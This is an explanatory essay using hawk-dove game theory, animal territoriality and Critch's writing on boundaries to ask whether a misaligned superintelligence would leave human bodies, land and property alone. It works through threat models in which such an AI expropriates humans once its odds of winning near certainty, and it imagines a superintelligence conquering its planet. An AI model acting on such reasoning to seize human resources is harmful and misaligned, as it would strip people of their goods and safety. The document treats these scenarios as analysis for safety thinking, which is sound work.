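# Could respect for boundaries emerge among agents whose values differ greatly?

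## The question and the game used to study it

In many disputes between territorial animals, the intruder leaves without a fight. *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit* lists butterflies, damselflies and social spiders among the animals in which newcomers withdraw regardless of the resident's strength, though other biologists dispute this. Disputes over mates can end the same way. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) describes an experiment by the primatologist Hans Kummer on hamadryas baboons, a species in which one male keeps one or several females to himself. Kummer put a male and an unfamiliar female together for fifteen minutes while a second male watched. When the second male then entered the enclosure, he avoided conflict and left the female with the first. Kummer later reversed the males' roles, using a different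 female, and again the first arrival kept her. A difference in strength between the males cannot explain both results.

No police force enforces these outcomes, and the rivals want the same thing for themselves. Some people who write about advanced AI find such cases hopeful. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* cites the gelada monkeys of Ethiopia, which let wolves roam close to their young. The wolves don't attack the young, probably because the monkeys help them find rodents. The essay argues that such arrangements can survive even when one species is vastly more powerful than the other. If so, a powerful AI with goals unlike human ones might leave people's bodies, land and savings alone.

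The AI in question is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. The hard case is a misaligned superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) makes the case harder by assuming that such a system gives human welfare no weight. This assumption is useful because any restraint the system still shows cannot come from kindness toward humans.

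A boundary here is a line around a body, place or stock of resources that others could cross and that its holder tries to control. The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the word more broadly in *Acausal normalcy* (2023), where he counts cell membranes, skin, garden fences, network firewalls and national borders as boundaries. He says that to respect a boundary is to approach it only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. Consent is too demanding a test for animals such as butterflies, and nobody can inspect the motives of some AIs, so in both cases respect has to mean something an observer could see, namely that a party that could cross the line stays out.

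### Possession and property

Staying out of an occupied territory is very different from honouring a title deed. Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the ‘economics of property rights’ devalues property and legal rights*, distinguishes possession, which is control of a resource, from property, which is a right that a legal authority recognises and enforces. Even a simple sale of property therefore involves at least three parties: the buyer, the seller and the state. Hodgson criticises economists for repeatedly conflating possession with property, which he says hides much of what legal property does. For example, an owner can borrow against a registered house because a court will uphold the lender's claim to it.

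Human ownership also differs from the animal pattern in that the first possessor usually passes goods on to someone else, according to *The continuing evolution of ownership*. Hunters of large game share the meat with their group, subjects in hierarchical societies give goods to people of higher status, and under titled property the goods go to whoever holds the title.

*On owning galaxies* rejects a belief, held by some well-known commentators, that property rights will outlast the arrival of superintelligence, so that today's OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. A share is property in Hodgson's sense, worth something only while registries and courts function and powerful parties obey them. The fact that a baboon keeps away from another male's mate is some reason to expect that possession can exist without a state, but very little reason to expect that shares can keep their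 value without one.

### The hawk-dove game

Biologists study contests over possession with a small model, the hawk-dove game. Two parties meet over one resource. Each either plays hawk, which means fighting until the other retreats or one of them suffers an injury, or plays dove, which means displaying and giving way if the other fights. V is the value of the prize and C is the cost of losing a fight (Maynard Smith and Parker write D for the latter). In biology the unit is expected offspring, but any unit will do. Two hawks have an even chance of winning, and two doves have an even chance of ending up with the prize. With V = 2 and C = 6, the payoffs to the party on the left are:

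| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −2 | V = 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

In a population of doves, each averages 1 per encounter, but a lone hawk gets 2 every time, so hawks multiply. Doves also spread in a population of hawks, where each hawk averages −2, because a lone dove retreats from every fight and gets 0. The population is stable when hawks and doves earn the same on average. If p is the share of hawks, a hawk earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and a dove earns (1 − p)V/2. These are equal when p = V/C, which is one third here.

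At that point everyone averages 0.67, compared with 1 if nobody fought. Injuries account for the difference, because one encounter in nine is between two hawks, and the loser's injury reduces its payoff by 6. If the value of the prize (V) were greater than the harm from injury (C), the doves would vanish and every encounter would be a fight.

The resting point is an example of an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. An ESS is a rule of behaviour that no rare alternative can outdo once nearly everyone follows it. By Maynard Smith and Parker's test, rule I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either I earns more against I than J does, or the two earn the same against I and I earns more against J than J earns against itself. The rule "play hawk one time in three" meets the second condition. Pure hawks and pure doves both earn 0.67 against it, the same as it earns against itself. But it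 averages −0.67 against a hawk, where another hawk would average −2, and 1.33 against a dove, where another dove would average 1.

Maynard Smith and Parker point out that an ESS is stable only against the alternatives the modeller has listed, so a new option can upset it. The idea also assumes a population in which successful rules spread, through inheritance or (among people) through imitation. Many AI agents that copy whatever works might form such a population, but a single superintelligence making one decision would not.

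### Differences between the contestants

The two parties have been interchangeable so far, but real contestants rarely are. Maynard Smith and Parker's main result is that a difference both sides can see will usually settle the contest without a fight. They sort these differences by what each one affects.

Some differences between contestants, called correlated asymmetries, affect who would win a fight or how much the prize is worth to each side. Fighting ability, which biologists call resource-holding power or potential, is a contestant's capacity to win an all-out fight. It may come from size, weapons, or a better position. The prize may also be worth more to one side, as when an owner has already built a nest on the territory and would have to start again elsewhere.

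An uncorrelated asymmetry is a visible difference that affects neither the chance of winning nor the value of the prize. The standard example is who arrived first, though Maynard Smith and Parker concede that probably no real difference is wholly without effect. They used the pure case because, if even a meaningless difference can settle a contest, intruders could give way to owners without a large difference in strength or stake. In *Asymmetric games*, Maynard Smith (1982) worked out the best-known rule based on such a difference, the Bourgeois rule, under which owners fight and intruders give way.

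The two sorts of asymmetry are hard to tell apart in the field, as the great tit shows. These birds breed better in woods than in hedgerows. When the ecologist John Krebs removed a male from his territory in a wood, a male from outside soon took the place. So other males had wanted the territory but had left its holder alone. Maynard Smith and Parker offer three explanations, all of which fit the observation. The holder may have been there first, which would be a largely uncorrelated asymmetry. He may have been bigger or older. Or the birds may have settled their ranks in the winter flock a few months earlier, which leaves open how they settled them.

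Both sides also have to judge the difference correctly. Horn size can settle a dispute between rams even if it predicts the winner of a fight rather badly, as long as both rams can see whose horns are bigger. If they can't, each may think his own are bigger, and they fight.

*Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) simulated pairs of animals that met repeatedly. Under the most successful strategies, the animals assessed each other for a limited period and then settled into a stable relationship without fights. Sharing was stable only when fighting did little harm and the two animals had similar fighting ability. In most other conditions the stable outcome was dominance, in which one animal regularly yields to the other. Peace between unequal animals is therefore fairly common in these models, but the weaker one may get little from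 it.

### When a stronger party holds back

Humans facing a much stronger AI would be in a lopsided contest. The textbook game gives both sides even odds, so it needs some additions before it can describe that contest.

Take a party that is considering whether to seize something from a holder who will fight for it. Call the would-be taker's chance of winning w. It stands to gain V with probability w and to suffer C with probability 1 − w. Let K be what the fight costs the taker even if it wins: time, energy, equipment, whatever damage the holder does on the way down. Let L be what the taker loses afterwards through the reactions of others, who may retaliate, refuse to trade or arm themselves. The taker does better by holding back when

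wV < (1 − w)C + K + L.

This restraint inequality extends the textbook game and is not a standard result, although most of its parts have precedents. In *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, an evolving trait for fighting ability determines both the chance of winning and the cost of losing, so a party with a high w may also have a low C. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, whose example is two strangers fighting over a parking space, assigns each participant an expected cost of fighting. The essayist Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs that joined in expropriating humans would each have to wonder who was next, which is a reason to include L.

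Set K and L to zero and keep V = 2 and C = 6. The inequality becomes 2w < 6(1 − w), and restraint ends once w passes 0.75. Maynard Smith and Parker reached the same threshold by another road. In their model of a contest between a large and a small animal, a population in which the large one gives way can be stable only if C/V exceeds w/(1 − w), where w is the large animal's chance of winning. Above 0.75, K and L have to make up the difference:

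| Taker's chance of winning (w) | Expected gain (wV) | Expected injury ((1 − w)C) | K + L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 | nothing needed |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.06 | 1.92 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The threat of injury weakens quickly as w approaches 1. At w = 0.99, it could deter the taker on its own only if C exceeded 198, about a hundred times the value of the prize. At w = 1, no value of C is large enough, so restraint depends entirely on K and L.

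Even when the inequality holds, the taker may still attack, because the calculation assumes that the holder fights. Suppose w is 0.7. The taker expects a net loss from attacking a holder that fights, but the holder expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 6 = −3.6 from resisting and 0 from running away. A taker that foresees that the holder will run can drop C and K from its calculation, and then only an L greater than V will stop it. Maynard Smith and Parker similarly noted that whenever a population could be stable with the strong giving way, it could also be stable with the weak giving way, and they thought the second pattern much more likely to evolve.

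The animal models also differ from the human case in who holds each role. According to *Evolutionary Game Theory*, a university teaching page, the hawk-dove game does not describe competition between two species. In the usual models, the same individual may be an owner one day and an intruder the next, so everyone gains something from a rule that favours owners. Humans facing a superintelligence would nearly always be the holders, and the AI nearly always the potential taker. The restraint inequality avoids this problem because it describes one party's decision, so the roles need not rotate, but it cannot show how a shared rule would arise.

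### Where values come in

Differences in what the parties believe in or care about affect the inequality only through each party's own V, C, K and L.

Thompson's example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and therefore wants zinc, which humans own. V is the extra paperclips it could make with the zinc. The AI would lower V to account for the harm to the owners only if it cared about their welfare. Other peculiarities of an AI can also change the game's variables. A system with many backup copies might count the destruction of one as a small C. A system that cared only about the next hour would give L little weight, since others take time to react. For an agent that valued violating boundaries for its own sake, V might exceed any loss it could realistically suffer.

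Each party weighs its own gains against its own losses, so nobody has to convert paperclips into human welfare to apply the test. This also means that sharing values does not guarantee peace. Two farmers with the same religion and tastes may fight over a field because both want it. A farmer and a paperclip maximiser might never fight if the maximiser loses less by buying zinc than by stealing it.

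### Four expectations

Writers disagree about which of these quantities, if any, would restrain a powerful AI. Some expect respect to arise as a convention whatever the parties value, because a common rule about who gives way spares them all from fighting. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch accordingly expects even very different civilisations to agree that stealing is bad. More sceptical writers hold that intruders respect owners only when a challenge isn't worthwhile, and that they will fight once their odds improve or they have nowhere else to go. Others emphasise L and expect the strong to hold back to protect trade and trust, which is why Salib and Goldstein (2026) want the law to let AI systems hold property and make contracts. The most pessimistic view, which Thompson calls conventional wisdom and argues against, is that a misaligned superintelligence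 would have a w close to 1 and little to fear from K or L, so it would take what humans have.

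## The view that respect arises as a convention, whatever the parties value

Some writers explain respect for boundaries as a convention, like the one that keeps drivers in Britain on the left. Each driver keeps left because the others do. Drivers don't need to share a religion or tastes, and the rule needs hardly any policing, since anyone who drives on the right will probably crash. Similarly, once most parties defend what they hold and stay off what others hold, a party that breaks the rule mostly gets into fights where it loses more than the prize is worth.

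### Why hawks and doves cannot spread

Maynard Smith and Parker expressed this idea mathematically. Suppose everyone follows the Bourgeois rule, fighting as owner and giving way as intruder, and each player is the owner in half of its encounters. Let V = 2 and C = 6, as before. The owner keeps the prize, worth 2, because the intruder leaves, and the intruder gets 0. Each player therefore averages 1 per encounter.

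A hawk that enters this population also gets 2 as owner. As intruder, it meets owners who fight back and averages −2, so its overall average is 0. A dove gets 1 as owner, because neither side fights and each is equally likely to get the prize. It gets 0 as intruder, so it averages 0.5. Both averages are below 1, so neither type can spread. In general, against a Bourgeois player, another Bourgeois player averages V/2, a dove averages V/4, and a hawk averages V/2 + (V − C)/4, which is less than V/2 whenever V is less than C.

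The rule can also take over a population that ignores ownership. Such a population's mix of hawk and dove is stable only as long as nobody can act on who owns what. Where everyone plays hawk one time in three, a rare Bourgeois player earns 0.67 per encounter like everybody else, since hawk and dove do equally well there. But when two Bourgeois players meet, they average 1 each, while a member of the old population averages 0.33 against a Bourgeois player.

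None of this depends on what the prize is or why each side wants it, as long as each would lose more from an injury than it would gain from the prize. The convention view therefore seems to give reason to hope that agents with alien goals could respect boundaries.

The derivation requires each player to be the owner in some contests and not in others. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* describes as standard the assumption that each member of a pair has a probability of one half of owning the resource. Maynard Smith and Parker met this requirement by assuming that the genes for fighting or yielding are independent of the genes that affect who becomes an owner. They noted that a population might instead settle contests by a bodily feature, such as skin colour, in which case some animals would usually have the favoured role and others rarely would.

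An individual that is always the intruder averages 0 under the Bourgeois rule. It would average −2 by fighting, so it should still give way, at least while it has something left to lose, a condition that critics of the model have emphasized. But it gets nothing in return for giving way, and it would do far better if everyone switched to a rule that favoured intruders.

How rules spread also matters. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* models players who copy an opponent that did better than they did. In the plain hawk-dove game, such a population becomes all hawks, because a hawk always does better than the dove it meets. The paper raises the Bourgeois rule as a possible remedy. But with V = 2 and C = 6, a hawk averages 0 against a Bourgeois player, who averages −1, so a player who copied the winner would still copy the hawk. The convention is safer among agents that judge a rule by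 how well it does over many encounters with many partners.

### Hume's rowers and Sugden's driftwood

The philosopher David Hume gave a similar account of human property in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought each person notices that he does better by leaving his neighbour's goods alone, provided the neighbour does the same, and their confidence grows as they watch each other keep to the rule. Hume compared this to two men rowing a boat, who pull their oars in time without having promised each other anything, because neither gets anywhere unless the other rows as well.

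People also have to agree on who possesses what, and Hume thought that imagination settles much of this. In his example, two Greek colonies each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The slower runner threw his spear into the gate before the faster one arrived, and the colonies quarrelled over which had taken possession. In the hawk-dove game, both sides in such a case believe they are the owner, so both fight. If one encounter in nine went this way, a population of Bourgeois players with V = 2 and C = 6 would average a payoff of 0.67 per encounter, no better than a population that ignored ownership.

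The economist Robert Sugden combined Hume's account with the biologists' game in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). His article *Spontaneous Order* (1989) describes a custom that no law required, in a village on the Yorkshire coast. The first person onto a stretch of shore after high tide could take whatever driftwood he liked. If he piled it above the tide line and put two stones on top, the others left it alone, but he lost his claim if he hadn't carried it off after two more high tides.

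Sugden used the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point to explain why first arrival so often decides ownership. A focal point is a solution that parties pick without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious. Who got there first is usually easy to see, and people who already use the rule for driftwood can extend it to berries or parking spaces. Sugden thought that the resulting conventions need not be fair, but that people come to resent those who break them, which gives a convention some moral force it lacked at the start.

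Herbert Gintis, another economist, applied a related model in *The Evolution of Private Property* (2007) to the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. An owner who values his goods this way will fight harder for them, and rivals who expect that will keep away even without a court to enforce ownership. Because owners have more at stake than intruders here, respect for ownership is not purely a convention.

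### The reversed rule

The main difficulty inside the convention view is that the same arithmetic supports the opposite rule. Under the reversed rule, intruders fight and owners give way. These are the average payoffs when each player owns half the time:

| | Against the Bourgeois rule | Against the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 0 |
| **Dove** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Bourgeois** | 1 | −0.5 |
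| **Reversed** | −0.5 | 1 |

Under the Bourgeois rule, owners fight for a resource and intruders retreat. Under the reversed rule, owners give way to intruders. Whenever the value of the resource (V) is less than the harm from losing a fight (C), each rule is stable, because an individual does best by following the rule that everyone else follows. Biologists hardly ever see the reversed rule, although it should be about as common as the Bourgeois rule if respect for owners were only a way of avoiding fights.

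One reply is that owners usually have slightly more at stake. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a contest in which the animal that displays longer wins, and the prize is worth more to the owner. Both rules were stable once established. But in a population that ignored the difference in value, a rare mutant that persisted when it had more to gain could spread, while a mutant that did the opposite could not. A small difference in stakes might therefore be enough to lead a population to adopt the Bourgeois rule. By the same logic, a population in which intruders had more to gain would adopt the reversed rule. This is worrying if the intruder is an AI that can put land or energy to much more use, by its own measure, than the owner can.

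A second reply, from Maynard Smith, is that the reversed rule leads to an infinite regress. An intruder who takes a territory becomes its owner, so the next visitor drives it out, and no one keeps a territory for long. Suppose a bird needs four weeks to raise a brood and has a 30 per cent chance of a visitor each week. It would always finish under the Bourgeois rule, but only 24 per cent of the time under the reversed rule.

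The regress leaves everyone worse off, but it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to defect. A lone owner that stands its ground in a population with the reversed rule still meets intruders that fight, and it loses on average unless the brood has become worth more than the injury it risks. So the regress is a good reason to expect such populations to do badly, but a weaker reason to expect them to change.

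Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, found that confusion over ownership can widen the conditions under which the Bourgeois rule is stable. An animal that arrives while the owner is away feeding, for example, may take itself for the owner. When animals met repeatedly, the rule had previously required owners to be better fighters, and such confusion partly removed that requirement. But the researchers concluded that confusion doesn't completely explain why the reversed rule is so rare.

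### When agents choose whom to visit

The models so far pair players at random. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018), Foley, Forber and colleagues let players choose their partners, which made the reversed rule more common.

In their simulations, each agent visits one other agent per round and the two play a hawk-dove game. The agents learn by simple reinforcement, so they become more likely to repeat an action the more reward it has brought them. Each one learns separately how to behave at home, how to behave on a visit, and whom to visit. The agents have no beliefs about what the others will do, yet they still arrive at conventions. This result is some of the best support for the convention view, because it means the parties need neither shared values nor much understanding.

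When visits were random and the payoffs symmetrical, about half the runs ended with hosts fighting and visitors yielding (the Bourgeois rule), and half with the reverse. When the agents also learned whom to visit, the reversed rule was by far the most common result. Foley and colleagues traced the cause to agents that happen to yield at home. Visitors do well there, so they come back and fight, which teaches the host to keep yielding. Eventually such a host visits another of the same kind and learns that it does well by fighting away from home. These two now follow the reversed rule, and the rest of the population soon learns it. The result held in populations of 20 to 2,000 agents. The Bourgeois rule became more common only when the payoffs strongly favoured fighting at home and yielding away.

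These simulations probably differ from the animal world in what a host gives up. A simulated host who yields either keeps its home or can easily find another. Similarly, a person who gives a guest the best chair gives up little, and Foley and colleagues suggest that this may be why customs of hospitality are common among humans. The infinite regress is not much of a problem in such a case, because the guest leaves and the host still has the house. Where homes are scarce and animals need them to survive, a territory is worth defending for its own sake, which Foley and colleagues take to be the main reason animals defend territories. If they are right, convention explains why many contests end without a fight, but not why the owner wins.

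In *Avoiding the bullies*, the same research group (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) added differences in power by ranking the agents by fighting ability. The stronger party in a fight got a payoff f, and the weaker one got 0. In their main example, a hawk got 1 against a dove, two doves got 0.6 each, and a dove got 0.4 against a hawk. Once f reached 0.4, the strongest agents no longer had a reason to yield to anyone, since fighting a hawk gave them at least as much as yielding. They began to play hawk both at home and away. With random visits and 20 agents, the convention broke down completely near f = 0.7, and the top half always fought while the bottom half always yielded.

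Partner choice prevented this collapse at every level of f. The weaker agents learned to avoid the bullies' homes and kept following a convention among themselves. At most about a fifth of the population became full-time hawks. In another version, where an agent's rank depended on its accumulated winnings, bullies lost visitors, grew poorer, fell in rank and became cooperative again, and all agents earned the same in the long run.

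Weak parties have protections in the model that they might lack in the real world, so this result is less encouraging for them than it looks. Hosts cannot turn visitors away, so agents who avoid a bully's home cannot keep the bully out of their own. The bully does little damage partly because every agent, however strong, makes exactly one visit per round. A powerful AI system could make many visits at once. It also might not grow poorer when others avoided it, if it could make what it needed by itself.

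Once f passed the threshold, the surviving convention was always the reversed rule. Every agent except the weakest could find a weaker one to be aggressive towards, so visitors learned to be hawks and hosts learned to be doves. If humans were the hosts and an AI the visitor, this convention would keep the peace by having the humans give the AI what it wanted.

### Boundaries as a fallback in bargaining

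People, states and presumably AI systems can negotiate, unlike the players in these models. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) argues that theories of negotiation have implicitly relied on boundaries.

A standard theory of bargaining starts from a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Critch points out that preferences alone don't determine this point. Adding the same number to all of a party's utilities leaves its choices unchanged, so the utilities have no natural zero that could stand for "no deal". What happens after failed talks also depends on how people behave during them. Someone who is threatened in a business meeting may have the other side arrested, when otherwise he would have gone home. The disagreement point stays fixed only if something protects it, and for many people that means having a home that others leave alone.

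A made-up example shows how a weak boundary can change a bargain. Two parties can produce 10 units together, while alone A can get 4 and B can get 2. If both value every unit equally, the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula, gives each side its fallback plus half the remaining 4 units, so A gets 6 and B gets 4. Now suppose B's boundary is so weak that A can wreck B's home without losing anything itself, and A credibly threatens to do so. B's fallback drops to 0, the remainder rises to 6, and the split becomes 7 to 3, so A gains a unit without taking anything from B's home.

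Critch proposes three questions for finding the fallback. Does a physical barrier already separate the parties? If not, does a social convention protect one? Failing that, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which position each would be in? He means boundaries, such as skin, whose location doesn't depend entirely on the holder's opinion. That helps with the problem of the spear in the gate, since even parties with nothing in common could often agree on where a body ends.

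He labels these proposals as research ideas, and they offer the weaker side less than they might seem to. If the stronger party can break any physical barrier and ignore any custom, the only question left is what the parties would have agreed to in ignorance of their strength, and a party that already knows it is stronger may not care about the answer. One reader, Vladimir Nesov, added that after a breach the parties may strike a new bargain behind a tighter and less comfortable boundary, and if that fails, another behind a still tighter one.

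### Would every civilisation call stealing bad?

Critch's later essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, tries to explain why very different agents would settle on a rule against taking. It starts with a familiar example of a focal point, in which two people have agreed to meet in Paris during the day but haven't set a place or time. Both know that the phones and internet are down across the city. Critch expects most readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. He thinks they would be even more confident if ten strangers were trying to join the same meeting, because the most popular choice of a larger group is easier to predict. People who don't want to make the trip for nothing then become more willing to go, which gives others more reason to go too.

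A reader who had lived in Paris for most of his life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. He put the question to Google's Gemini model, which chose the Eiffel Tower when he asked in English and the Notre-Dame square when he asked in French. Focal points depend on what the parties have in common, then, and agents from different civilisations might have very little. (Human property law is one candidate for a focal point among AI systems, which have all learned from human writing.)

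Critch therefore looks for a question that any civilisation could understand. He defines stealing as violating the resource boundaries of an agent "capable of mutual coordination", without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. He then imagines asking members of every kind of successful civilisation whether stealing is good or bad. They cannot communicate, and everyone knows that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. "Bad" means only that the stealing counts against an action, other things being equal. The argument runs as follows:

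1. Anything with an internal structure, from a cell to a civilisation, needs some of its resources to stay where it expects them. Stealing disrupts this, so most civilisations, weighted by population, would probably develop some norm against it.
2. A civilisation whose accepted norm was "stealing is good" is hard to imagine. Its members would have to spend so much on guarding against one another that long-term plans would suffer.
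3. The case against stealing is short and general, while the case for it needs contrived assumptions. Intelligent beings would notice this difference.
4. Since they are all trying to match one another, each would expect the others to notice it too, and "bad" would become the obvious answer.

The argument is strongest on order within a society, where it resembles the infinite regress. A society in which nobody can keep anything will not build much. The argument is weaker on dealings between groups, because many societies have forbidden theft among their own members and praised raids on outsiders. Critch answers that groups belong to something larger, which also does better without theft, and that even a raiding society could work out the argument's conclusion. A reader objected that such a society would find the question unnatural and split it in two, answering that stealing from insiders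 is obviously bad and stealing from outsiders is obviously good. Critch disagreed about outsiders, but allowed that most civilisations might think it better to steal from an outsider than from an insider.

Critch distinguishes recognising a norm from obeying it. He describes communities he has known in which anyone trying to match the common answer would have said that premarital sex was bad, though most people were having it. A superintelligence could likewise agree that stealing is bad and steal anyway. A norm that everyone recognises changes nothing in the restraint inequality unless some party acts on it, for instance by refusing to deal with thieves, which would raise L. Critch also claims that an agent with almost any goal has some reason to be predictable and to look like a good partner. The strength of that reason depends on how much the agent needs partners.

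His definition of stealing further limits the conclusion because it excludes stable predation and parasitism, in which everybody anticipates the pattern of control. An AI that took a fixed share of everything humans produced, on the same date every year, would arguably not be stealing under this definition. The definition also covers only parties capable of mutual coordination. Humans can coordinate in the sense that they can make and keep agreements, but it is less clear that a superintelligence would consider them worth coordinating with.

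### Very large gaps in power

Several readers of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* pressed this last point. Wei Dai, a well-known writer on the forum where the essay appeared, said he regularly shuts down AI coding agents and reclaims their resources. He imagined a civilisation of countless agents loyal to one central superintelligence that had taken over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat. Its members might think stealing was good, because asking for permission wastes resources, or the question might never come up. He argued that the norm against stealing depends on two human limits that advanced AI could remove: people cannot make others share their goals, and they gain only a limited amount from seizing resources because they cannot create loyal agents to use them fully.

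Critch replied by asking how often Dai interfered. He suggested that if someone redirects a coding agent at nearly every step, it makes more sense to draw the boundary around the person and the agent together, so that no boundary has been crossed. Dai thought this missed his main point, and the reply doesn't address the imagined conquest. In his essay, Critch calls such invasions bad by the standard of the imagined vote but accepts that they probably happen.

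Another reader could see why parties within a few orders of magnitude of each other in power would need norms of coordination, but wanted a better reason to extend those norms to grass. Critch agreed that the norm protects grass much less than it protects humans, but insisted that a little protection is still different from none. The reader found this fairly persuasive. However, people who grant that a lawn has some tiny value still mow it, so this argument may not reassure anyone who expects to be as weak relative to other agents as grass is to humans.

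Critch's most direct reply came when a reader proposed that the common answer would favour exploiting sentient beings that have no power. He doubted it, because any being might become powerless one day and would want a norm of mercy as insurance. He was less sure of this than of the norm against stealing, and he said he was not at all confident about how widely civilisations would follow it. A superintelligence that expected to stay ahead of everyone would have little reason to want such insurance, unless it took seriously Critch's further suggestion that someone more powerful might be watching from outside the world, or might arrive later.

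Hume had considered the same case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak in body and mind ever to resist them or make them feel the effects of resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people's dealings with them, and the creatures could own nothing. A convention of property has to be useful to those who keep it, and Hume thought the stronger side would have no use for one.

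## The view that owners are respected only when challenging them does not pay

Hume's imagined creatures owned nothing because they were too weak to resist anyone. The biologist Alan Grafen, in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (1987), considered animals that own nothing because others hold all the territories. He argued that an animal with no prospect of becoming an owner risks little by fighting, so it has no reason to follow a convention that favours owners. He called this the desperado effect.

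Grafen objected that V and C are not fixed, because both depend on how everyone else behaves. He did not dispute Maynard Smith and Parker's algebra, under which even an individual that is always the intruder does better to walk away.

### How respect for owners undermines itself

In a population of birds where none respects ownership, a bird that wins a territory will probably lose it soon, so it gains little by winning. But a bird that dies in a fight loses a good deal, because it might have held a territory a month later.

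Now suppose the whole population respects owners. A bird that wins a territory can expect to keep it for a long time, which raises V. A bird without a territory has little chance of ever getting one, so it gives up little by risking its life, which lowers C. The Bourgeois rule is stable only while V is less than C, so it becomes less stable as the population follows it more consistently.

C can fall even when losing a fight means death, because biologists measure C in future offspring. It is the difference between the number an animal can expect if it retreats and the number it can expect if it fights and loses. An animal that would never have bred therefore loses nothing by this measure if it dies.

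A made-up example shows how much the gain from winning a fight and the loss from losing one can vary. Suppose a territory is worth two offspring to its holder, birds can't breed without one, and the loser of a fight always dies. A bird that retreats has some chance, q, of finding a vacant territory later, so retreating is worth 2q. Compared with retreating, winning a fight adds 2 − 2q and losing subtracts 2q.

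| Chance of finding a vacancy (q) | V | C | Fighting pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When q is 0.75, C is three times V, as in the earlier example with 2 and 6. The bird should then stay away from any owner it would beat less than 75% of the time. When q is 0.10, it should attack even an owner it would beat only 20% of the time.

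Grafen's argument depends on three conditions: territories last for some time, animals cannot breed without one, and vacant territories are rare. Small departures from these conditions make only a small difference. He thought the argument also covered owners who are better fighters than intruders. In his account, an intruder with little other chance of breeding will attack even if it will probably lose, so a strong owner has to fight for its territory and not just display its strength. Maynard Smith and Parker had instead expected visible differences in strength to settle most contests without serious fighting.

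The speckled wood butterfly meets none of the three conditions. These butterflies occupy patches of sunlight on the woodland floor. A patch may be gone two hours later, new patches keep appearing, and some mating probably happens elsewhere. An intruder that leaves has a good chance of finding another patch soon, so Grafen accepted that the Bourgeois rule could be stable here. He added that where vacancies are common, the owner also has little reason to fight, since it too could soon find somewhere else.

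### Permanent losers

Ownership is one of the differences that Grafen called divisive asymmetries. An asymmetry is divisive if respecting it means that some individuals, from some point in their lives, will always be on the losing side. Adult size is another example. If the smaller animal always gave way and only winners bred, the smallest adults would never breed, and they would have no reason to go on giving way.

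Age is different because a young animal that gives way to its elders will be old itself one day, and younger animals will then give way to it. Fighting now might kill it before then, so it has a reason to wait, even though it loses to every older animal in the meantime.

The opposite rule, under which the old give way to the young, is not stable. An old animal would have to give way for the rest of its life, so it has little to lose by fighting. Under either rule, each animal gets a turn on both sides, but when the young give way to the old, those giving way have future benefits that they would risk by fighting.

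### What the Bourgeois rule can still settle

Grafen concluded that the Bourgeois rule can be stable only in contests whose outcome does not matter greatly to the animals. Maynard Smith had cited male lions, which use the rule to settle disputes over females in heat. Access to females matters enormously to a male lion over his life, but each dispute concerns only one female. Grafen expected animals to fight seriously over long-term territories, even at the risk of death.

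Grafen then had to explain why owners so often seem to win without a fight. An animal looking for a vacant territory has to find out whether a territory already has an owner, so it approaches, provokes any owner into showing itself, and leaves. It may also test several owners before attacking the weakest. An observer who saw many retreats and one fight might conclude that intruders respect ownership, when the intruder had been choosing a target. Grafen therefore distinguished respect for ownership from respect for owners. On his account, owners win real fights because they are good at fighting.

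The two accounts also differ on how much fighting to expect. If every animal followed the Bourgeois rule, territories would change hands only when owners abandoned them, and no animal would be harmed by fighting. Grafen expected the harm from fighting to be roughly proportional to the number of animals without a territory.

### How fighting changes the prospects of those who wait

The same desperation should affect owners. An owner that loses its territory joins the animals without prospects, so it has as much reason to fight as the intruder. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, pointed out that Grafen's argument therefore doesn't by itself predict any difference in aggression between the two. They also extended his point about V and C by noting that fights kill some of the animals waiting for a territory, which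 improves the prospects of the rest.

Their model contains owners and floaters, the biologists' word for animals without a territory. Each owner produces one offspring per unit of time, which starts life as a floater. Floaters take any vacant territory they find. They also come across occupied territories, where they can challenge the owner or leave. If both sides fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser dies with probability d. The modellers choose the rates at which owners and floaters die from other causes, but the number of floaters and the rate at which each one finds vacancies depend on how many animals die.

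When owners always defend their territories, a floater does better to challenge if

floaters' death rate from other causes > rate at which a floater finds vacancies × d.

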